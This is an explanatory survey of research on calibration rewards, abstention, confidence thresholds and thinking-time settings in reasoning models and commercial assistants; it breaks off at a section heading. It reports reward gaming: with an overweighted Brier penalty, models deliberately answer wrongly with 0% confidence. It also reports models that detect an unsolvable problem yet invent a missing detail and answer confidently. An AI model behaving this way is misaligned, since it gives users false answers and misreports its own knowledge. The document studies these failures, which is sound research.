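The usual training for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Like grading by plain accuracy, this encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. After its reasoning trace, the model gives an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

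R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

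p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An unlikely guess still gets a small positive reward if the model states its low confidence accurately. RLCR therefore discourages confident guessing but leaves a small incentive to guess, so another part of the system has to decide whether to show the user a doubtful answer.

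### Rewards that teach a model to fail

The balance between the two terms matters because a model rewarded only with the negative Brier score could earn the maximum every time by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which combinations avoid this problem. If the Brier term has a weight k, an honest model earns an average of

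p − kp(1 − p)

If the calibration penalty has weight k = 2, a model that answers correctly with probability p and reports p as its confidence has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence. When k is at most 1, an honest attempt never earns less on average than a deliberate failure. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest weight for which this holds.

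Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. They made some questions harder by removing some of the paragraphs.

| Accuracy by difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term with weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term with weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

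With the double weight, the model lost more than half of its right answers on the hard questions. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which counts as wrong on this test, though a user might prefer it to a bad guess. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level on one set of math problems but hardly changed it on another.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the stated probability is also risky, because that penalty has no upper limit. In Damani and colleagues' artificial prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic version made no valid predictions, while one trained with the Brier version got 34.4% right. But on realistic questions, the logarithmic version did only slightly worse than RLCR.

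### Results of training for calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of multi-paragraph questions, from a dataset called HotpotQA, and then tested it on six other sets, including SimpleQA, TriviaQA and mathematics:

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
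| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on the unfamiliar sets, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on them. After training on mathematics instead, calibration error on math problems was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same.

The results behind these averages vary by dataset. On SimpleQA, RLCR got 12.1% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.34, which corresponds to an average confidence of roughly 46%. The model with ordinary training got 12.4% right and gave nearly full confidence every time. RLCR lowered confidence in wrong answers but did not reduce their number. Its AUROC of 0.60 means that its confidence was only slightly useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, an easy set where both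 models got about 91% right, RLCR's confidence was too low. Its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the other model, whose near-certainty was close to its actual accuracy.

Part of RLCR's improvement could come simply from writing an analysis of possible errors, so the researchers tested the reward and the analysis separately:

| | Tokens per HotpotQA answer | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, calibration error |
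|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Writing the analysis more than doubled the length of the response but only slightly reduced the ordinary model's calibration error. The new reward reduced calibration error far more while adding only about 20 tokens. Yoon and colleagues also found that the passage in which a model assesses its own confidence contributes little.

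Training a second model to judge the first one's answers is a strong alternative to RLCR. The best such judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On math problems, it matched RLCR's calibration and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. RLCR did better on most measures for unfamiliar questions, and it doesn't require running a second large model.

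### Later tests and variations

Other researchers have since reproduced the main result. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on unfamiliar reasoning and factual questions. Calibration error was 0.48 with ordinary training and 0.22 with RLCR, while accuracy rose from 47.2% to 51.0%. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved 52.1% of math problems after RLCR and 59.5% after ordinary training. The proof that RLCR's reward favors the best answer applies to an ideal model, and actual training can fall short of that ideal.

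Lee and Lee's own method reduces this loss by asking the model to state a second confidence within its reasoning. The reward penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and it also penalizes high confidence stated in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With this method, the Llama model got 56.7% of the math problems right, and Qwen3-8B's calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell to 0.17.

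Preparing a model before this kind of training can improve its calibration, but it can also lower its accuracy. Damani and colleagues first trained one model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. It became better calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. The model often found the right answer in its trace and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a preparatory stage that teaches the model to state low confidence in wrong answers without teaching it to imitate them. This stage improved calibration with five different confidence rewards without lowering accuracy.

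Training is also less direct when the model writes its confidence as text. The model samples the number like any other token, so training can only reward or penalize the result. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead trains a numerical output directly on its error. It reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compares on mathematics and code.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) concludes that calibration training mainly teaches a model to put an existing internal signal into words, so that it expresses uncertainty instead of confidence when it is wrong. That would explain how a small change in the reward can greatly improve calibration while barely changing accuracy.

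## Choosing between answering, thinking longer and declining

A system choosing between answering, thinking longer and declining needs to take into account the harm a mistake or a delay would cause, as well as the model's confidence. For example, 80% confidence may be enough for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and declining earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

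p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

This is positive only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer (c = 1), the model should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. At c = 20, the threshold is 0.952. Terven and colleagues use the same scoring rule on a different scale, with τ equal to c/(1 + c). The trade-off is much older than language models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), on training models with penalties for errors, cites C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on error and rejection in pattern recognition.

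He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that if every answered question has an above-threshold chance of being right, accuracy among answered questions must be above the threshold too. This holds only if the confidence is accurate. The overconfident answers from GPT-5.6-sol described earlier, 83% of which were right, would pass the threshold at c = 20 and lose 2.57 each on average. For some models no threshold would help. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model at its low setting had nearly the same average confidence in hallucinated answers as in correct ones.

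Declining can also carry a penalty, for example when a user has to look elsewhere. If that penalty is d, the threshold for answering drops to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and d = 1, it is 0.6 instead of 0.8.

### What more thought is worth

If a model has a confidence of 0.6 and the penalty is c = 4, answering scores 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 on average, so declining, which scores 0, is better. Suppose more thought would move its confidence to either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance. The model would answer at 0.9, scoring 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 on average, and decline at 0.3. The expected value of thinking longer is therefore 0.25, and it is worthwhile if the delay and computation lower the score by less than that.

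Average confidence is 0.6 before and after thinking, so if the model had to answer in both cases, it would still lose 1 on average. The gain comes entirely from separating good answers from bad ones, which helps only if the model is allowed to decline.

The same change in confidence has a different value at different penalties:

| Cost of a mistake (c) | Threshold | Best score without thinking | Average score after thinking | Gain |
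|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thinking longer helps most when the model's current confidence is at the threshold for answering. It doesn't help at c = 20, because even a confidence of 0.9 would be too low to answer.

The example leaves out the benefit of switching answers. When confidence in one answer falls to 0.3, the model may find that another has become more likely. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.7, switching to it earns 0.4 at c = 1, and the average score after thinking rises from 0.40 to 0.60. Switching probably accounts for the larger part of the gain from thinking on mathematics problems. If a model has no information about a fact, further thought should not change its confidence, so thinking longer has no value at any penalty.

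In practice, the effect of thinking on the model's confidence is unknown in advance. He and Feng trained a controller to predict it before calling a slow model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead uses a probe during the trace to estimate whether the trace is likely to fail, and abandons it if so. In tests with two models and two datasets, the abandoned traces were wrong more often than average, and more often than those that competing methods abandoned.

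### Longer thinking with a confidence threshold

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested thinking longer and declining together. They gave two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and used budget forcing to set the length of each reasoning trace, from 500 to 8,000 tokens. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens. Every AIME answer has three digits, so differences in answer length did not distort this measure. The system withheld any answer whose confidence was below a threshold, which they set at 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

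With the threshold at 0, the models answered everything and accuracy rose with the budget. At 0.95, they answered few problems on small budgets but got nearly all of those right. Larger budgets produced more right answers, but accuracy among answered problems sometimes fell. Jurayj and colleagues checked whether longer reasoning led the models to abandon right answers, and found that R1's average confidence in its right answers rose with the budget, even as the number of right answers grew. The lower accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from attempting more problems.

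A larger thinking budget can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the penalty c for each wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers five problems on a small budget, all correctly, and twelve on a large budget, eleven correctly. If each correct answer earns one point, the score rises from 5 to 10 when c = 1 but falls from 5 to −9 when c = 20.

Jurayj and colleagues scored R1 and s1 with the penalty for a wrong answer, c, set to 0 ("exam odds"), 1 ("Jeopardy odds") and 20 ("high-stakes odds"). At c = 0, the two models improved about equally with more thinking. At c = 1, both scored much higher when they answered only at a confidence of 0.95 or more than when they answered everything, and R1 did much better than s1 at large budgets. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would not have shown that difference. The researchers don't claim that 0.95 is the best threshold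 for c = 1, and for a well-calibrated model the best threshold would be 0.5.

The test has only 30 problems, so if a model answers ten of them, a single mistake changes its accuracy among answered questions by ten percentage points. The test also covers only mathematics, where more computation usually helps. On the factual questions that Zhao and colleagues used, higher coverage mostly meant more wrong answers.

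### Questions that have no answer

For some questions, declining is right whatever the penalty. If a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight, thinking longer won't produce the dose. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions include ones that lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise, or ask about things nobody knows, matters of opinion or events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions themselves by deleting everything before the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines. Any response that avoids a definite answer counts as declining, including a request for clarification.

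Abstention dropped by an average of 24% in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, compared with the ordinary models that developers had built them from (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively). This average included mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. Rewarding verifiably correct answers may be a cause. In Tülu 3, whose developers published a model from each stage of training, abstention generally improved during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context, and then got worse in the last stage, which uses such rewards.

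Larger thinking budgets usually made models worse at abstaining. As its budget rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1 got more answerable questions right, but its abstention rate did not improve on one set of incomplete math problems and fell on another. The distilled DeepSeek model followed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each response counted as declining, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The questions' labels also contain errors. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) argues that these errors, and grouping several kinds of abstention under one label, make methods look more alike than they are. That could partly explain why Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no benefit from larger models, but it would not explain a drop of 24%.

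### Retests in 2026

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer pairs of open models, using 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set of math problems with a missing number. The reasoning models still declined unanswerable questions less reliably than they solved answerable ones, and this gap was larger than in the ordinary versions. The gap somewhat overstates how much reasoning training harms abstention, because it also grows when the training improves answers to answerable questions.

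All the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than people. The 83 people in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write longer traces when they should have declined. But the people had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to decline without being given that choice, though their prompt mentioned that information might be missing.

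Commercial models still answer many questions they should decline. *TIAR* (2026) gives these abstention rates on unanswerable questions from AbstentionBench:

| Type of question | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed math problems | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| False assumptions | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Answers that have changed since training | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |

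The percentages match whole numbers out of 53, 27 and 56 questions, so the samples were probably that small. GPT-5.2's lead on math problems would then be three questions. The differences in the last row are too large to be due to chance, although they may depend on when each model's training data ended.

Higher effort did not make the problem worse in a newer model that writes code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, but each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect.

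A model can abstain often without declining the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Eight models answered both versions three times at high effort. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. Only the two largest increases, 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, were statistically significant.

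From these figures, about 54% of Astra's abstentions came when the right answer was missing, compared with 50% for random abstention. Declining both versions is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the Arctic finding, because it can't tell when the right option is missing. A rate near 50% therefore isn't necessarily a failure. Wilcox and colleagues count declining as a mistake whenever the right answer is listed, so their result measures what the models know about the Arctic as well as their willingness to decline.

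### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

On math problems with missing information, models often detect the flaw but answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were instructed to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but they declined only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems on the main test. In the remaining cases, they either invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

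The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most were right over 80% of the time by the end of the trace. The researchers also interrupted traces and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it gave a correct refusal at one of these interruptions. They then asked why the problem was unsolvable and often got a correct explanation, but asking this reveals that the problem has a flaw. The probes are better evidence that the models had detected the flaw themselves, although the probes may partly have learned quirks of how the unsolvable problems were generated.

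In the failed cases, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability than in the successful ones. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probe to monitor the reasoning and, when it detected a flaw, steered the model toward declining. The weakest model then declined 61% of unsolvable problems, up from 17%, and the strongest declined 78%, up from 54%. Their accuracy on solvable problems fell by 1.1 and 1.5 points, respectively.

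Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about the first quarter of a reasoning trace to identify the missing information. They trained four models with a reward that penalizes reasoning beyond that point. On average, abstention improved by 14.7% and traces became 44% shorter.

A prompt can achieve a similar improvement. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a problem in which the model must calculate the price of a 36-minute payphone call without being given the initial rate. Qwen3 models tend to notice the omission within a few sentences, but then assume a rate and calculate a price. Even when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing premise in its trace, it answered more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if the question was answerable and to abstain if it was not. They also trained the model for ten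 steps, on the payphone problem alone, to behave without the added sentences as it would with them.

| Qwen3-4B | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Tokens per unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.6% | 47.0% | 4,524 |
| Two-sentence prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 1,647 |
| Training on one problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 2,117 |

The prompt contains no facts about the problems, so the model must already have been able to recognize many of the flaws. Training on a version of the payphone problem with the rate restored gave no such improvement.

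More than half of the test questions were unanswerable, which favors the trained model. It scores 11.3 points higher than the prompt on unanswerable questions and 3.2 points lower on answerable ones. If success on both kinds of question counts equally, training is better only when more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. Few assistants are likely to get that many, so the prompt may be the better choice. The training result also depends on the example used. Six other unanswerable problems, each used alone, gave overall scores of 67% to 84%, while the payphone problem gave 86.6%.

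### Scoring that rewards guessing

If models can recognize a flawed question and still answer it, their training or evaluation may be discouraging them from declining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is largely due to scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". This is the decision rule with c = 0, so the threshold is zero and no guess can lower the score. A model that declines when unsure will rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, which gives developers who want to top a leaderboard a reason to train models to guess.

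Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Search tools don't remove the problem either, because the tests still reward guessing when a search fails.

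"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the main tests to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A wrong answer then loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. With c = t/(1 − t), the rule above gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. For 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have similarly deducted points for wrong answers.

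Stating the confidence target matters because how often a model should decline depends on it. If a test doesn't include its penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, a high penalty favors cautious models over bold ones, and a low penalty does the reverse. If the instructions give the target, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it declines. Graders can check whether it does by comparing its errors at different targets, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

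Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they don't test whether changing the scores would change the models. Tülu's abstention rate fell during its last training stage, which fits their argument because that stage rewards right answers. But the same incentives produced both OpenAI's cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini and the earlier o4-mini, which almost never declined a SimpleQA question, so leaderboards can't be decisive. The proposed scoring also treats all mistakes on a question as equally bad, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. It is harder to apply to a long answer in which some statements are right and others wrong.

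Some tests already penalize errors, such as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test whose index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which corresponds to c = 1. In results from early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56% of questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 55%, so the older model would rank first by accuracy alone. But the older model's index score was 16 and the newer model's was 33, so they must have given wrong answers to about 40% and 22% of the questions, respectively.

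### Training a model to follow a stated target

A stated penalty helps only if models respond to it. He et al. describe an earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, in which researchers put a different target in each training prompt and used the matching penalty as the reward. The model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. Other researchers suggested that one model might lack the capacity to serve every risk preference.

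He and colleagues traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and half wrong. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, which the rescaling leaves unchanged. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so they also become 1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect. It can matter only in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

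Their method leaves out the division. On its own, this would make the penalty grow without limit as the target approaches 1, and a few prompts with high targets could dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiply all the rewards for a prompt by a positive factor that is smaller for higher targets. Because the factor is the same for every response to a prompt, it doesn't change whether answering or declining is better. They introduce it gradually, which keeps the difference between targets strong early in training.

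On eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge, the trained Qwen3-4B model did adjust to the target:

| Stated target | Declined | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 19% | about 68% |
| 0.9 | about 49% | about 81% |

Models trained with the earlier method or with a single fixed penalty barely changed. But an accuracy of 81% is below the 90% target, so the model had learned to adjust in the right direction but not far enough. By these averages, it was right on about 41% of all questions and wrong on about 10% at the higher target. With a penalty of 9, its total score would be negative, so declining every question would have scored better.

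Rewarding refusals directly can make a model decline too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), question-answering agents that used search gave more reliable answers when trained with a larger fixed reward for refusing, but they got far fewer questions right. Training a model to report its confidence, as Damani and colleagues did, avoids fixing the penalty in advance.

### Handing uncertain questions to a person

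A system can also pass a question to someone who may know the answer. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and declining scores 0. If the person is right with probability r and consulting them lowers the score by h, passing the question on has an expected score of r − c(1 − r) − h. With r = 0.95 and c = 4, this is better than declining if h is below 0.75.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested this on 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH set. Their simpler system, "Ask", measures uncertainty by the length of the reasoning trace and hands over the questions with the longest traces. Qwen3 235B-A22B got 2.8% of the questions wrong on its own. When it handed over 7.5% of them, its error rate on the rest fell below 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% as the share of questions it handed over increased to 20%, with most of the gain coming by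 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to control the length of its thinking.

These results assume that the person answers instantly and never makes a mistake. The Qwen model alone made 14 errors. Handing about 37 questions to the person left at most four or five errors, so the model had answered at least nine of those questions wrongly and up to 28 correctly. If the person made mistakes on more than about a quarter of these 37 difficult questions, the combined system could do worse than the model alone. Taking ten minutes on each would also add 45 seconds to the model's average of 126 seconds per question.

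The second system, "Fail Fast, or Ask", is designed to reduce the delay. A faster model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, receives each question first and uses the P(True) method to estimate the chance that its answer is right. If the estimate is high, it answers. If the estimate is in the middle, it passes the question to the reasoning model, and if the estimate is low, it sends the question to the person. When the fast model handled 60% of the questions without calling the reasoning model, average response time fell by 38% with Qwen3 as the reasoning model and by 37% with DeepSeek R1.

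These savings are smaller than the models' speeds suggest. Llama takes about 12 seconds and Qwen3 about 126, so calling Qwen3 on only 40% of questions should cut the average time by about half. But those questions are harder than average, and Qwen3 takes longer on them. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Sending the hardest questions directly to the person offsets only part of it.

The faster system also makes more mistakes. Averaged over handover rates from 0% to 20%, accuracy on the questions left to the models fell from 99% to 93% with Qwen3, which is below the 97% that Qwen3 achieves without help. When the fast model handled half of the questions, the system had to hand over 15–20% of them before its error rate fell below the reasoning model's own.

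## Thinking time in deployed assistants and how users read the wait

In the research systems described so far, a measure of confidence usually determines whether a model thinks longer. Assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also vary their thinking time, but the companies attribute this to the complexity of the request and the user's settings. Their guides to these features mention no measure of confidence.

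### How assistants set thinking time

ChatGPT now mostly lets users choose how long the model thinks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on paid plans can select Instant, Medium or High, and some plans add Extra High and Pro. Free and Go users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" option for harder questions. Usage limits can override the user's choice. When subscribers to the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 at Medium, regardless of how hard their next question is.

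When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each message. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reports that some users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to steer costly requests toward cheaper models. OpenAI then let users pick the mode themselves.

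OpenAI has since removed automatic switching from most plans. According to *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026), Free and Go users lost it while GPT-5.2 was current, and Plus and Pro users lost it on September 14, 2026. Enterprise and Edu workspaces no longer have it either, except those set up for specialized medical routing (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*).

On the Business plan, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while the user has Instant selected. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains how to adjust this behavior but not what triggers it. The release note on the Free and Go change, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, said only that ChatGPT had used the reasoning model when it "determined it might help". ChatGPT could have based that decision on the wording of the question, the model's uncertainty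 or both.

Anthropic leaves more of the decision about when to think to the model. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude weighs how complex each request is and decides whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Developers can set an effort level, which shifts this decision without fixing a number of tokens. Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort (the default), and always thinks at the two levels above that. Anthropic says adaptive thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2.

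Instructions in the prompt also affect whether an assistant thinks before responding. For developers whose assistant thinks too often, Anthropic suggests adding a passage that ends "When in doubt, respond directly." This presumably refers to doubt about whether thinking would help. But a model that applied it to doubt about its answer would skip thinking when it was uncertain, while the research systems think longer in that case.

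Google's models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default, within a thinking level that developers can change, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. The starting level is medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash, minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite and high for the preview of 3.1 Pro. In the Gemini app, people choose between the Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro models, as described in Google's *Use Gemini Apps*. Since July 2026, the menu has also had a single "Extended Thinking" option, according to Android Authority's *Gemini app's latest UI change* (2026).

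| Product | Who or what sets the thinking time | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, most plans | The user | Selected level, plan and remaining allowance |
| ChatGPT Business on Instant | ChatGPT, which can add reasoning | Not disclosed |
| Claude, for developers | The model, guided by the effort level | Complexity, and whether thinking would help |
| Gemini, for developers | The model, within a thinking level | Complexity |
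| Gemini app | The user | Selected model and thinking option |

### Complexity and uncertainty

Complexity is a reasonable basis for deciding when to think in mathematics and programming, where hard problems usually look hard, but it is a worse guide for factual questions. Anthropic's example of a request that may get no thinking is a simple factual question. Calderon and colleagues found, however, that thinking helps models produce stored facts that they cannot recall directly. A question about one of those facts can be as short and plain as one the model answers instantly, so a model that judged only by appearance would skip thinking in some cases where it helps.

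Claude and Gemini may consider more than how hard a question looks when they decide whether to think. A model's activations give some indication, before it answers, that it will make a mistake, and training could teach the model to use that information in the decision. A judgment about whether reasoning "would improve the answer" might well take uncertainty into account, but neither Anthropic nor Google says whether it does.

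Effort settings can also change more than the length of the reasoning trace. In the coding tool Claude Code, effort affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks its work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. At lower effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for more context than to use tokens working something out. When a request leaves out a necessary detail, asking may be the better response, and higher effort could make the model less likely to ask. Higher effort could also help if the model finds the detail in a file, but that improvement would come from the added information rather than from more thinking.

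In *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, which covers its tools for longer tasks, OpenAI warns that higher effort "does not always produce a better result" and "cannot supply missing information or access".

### Error rates at different settings

The AA-Omniscience test shows what happens to one current model's errors as its effort rises. Artificial Analysis built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and revised it in October 2026 to remove questions that had become too easy. Subtracting the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) from accuracy gives the wrong-answer rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has these results for Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest net score:

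| Effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% | 64 |
| Extra high | 78% | 13% | 9% | 65 |
| Max | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Because the published scores are whole numbers, each figure for wrong answers could be off by about a point. From high to max effort, Claude gained roughly two right answers per hundred questions, with no sign of more wrong ones. This is better than GPT-5's result in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where wrong answers rose with longer thinking. But GPT-5's increase came between low and high effort, and Claude already thinks on almost every request at high. Since all three Claude settings involve a lot of thinking, the results can't show whether going from little thinking to a lot still turns refusals into mistakes.

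Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra's net score on the earlier version of the test was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. Rounding alone could account for the difference.

A flat net score can also hide a change in behavior. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the earlier questions. The newer model got 67.2% right, up from 65.4%, but the published rates imply that its wrong answers also rose, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The two increases cancel out, so both models have a net score of about 43. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted four, Fable 5 would lead by more than five points per hundred questions. Anthropic describes the same pattern in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right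 and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

The choice of model can matter much more than the effort setting. Artificial Analysis also calculates a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon's rate at high effort is 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's rate at max. But its net score is outside the top three, which means it got at most about 66% right and left almost a third of the questions unanswered or partly answered. A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the test.

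### Slower responses seem more thoughtful

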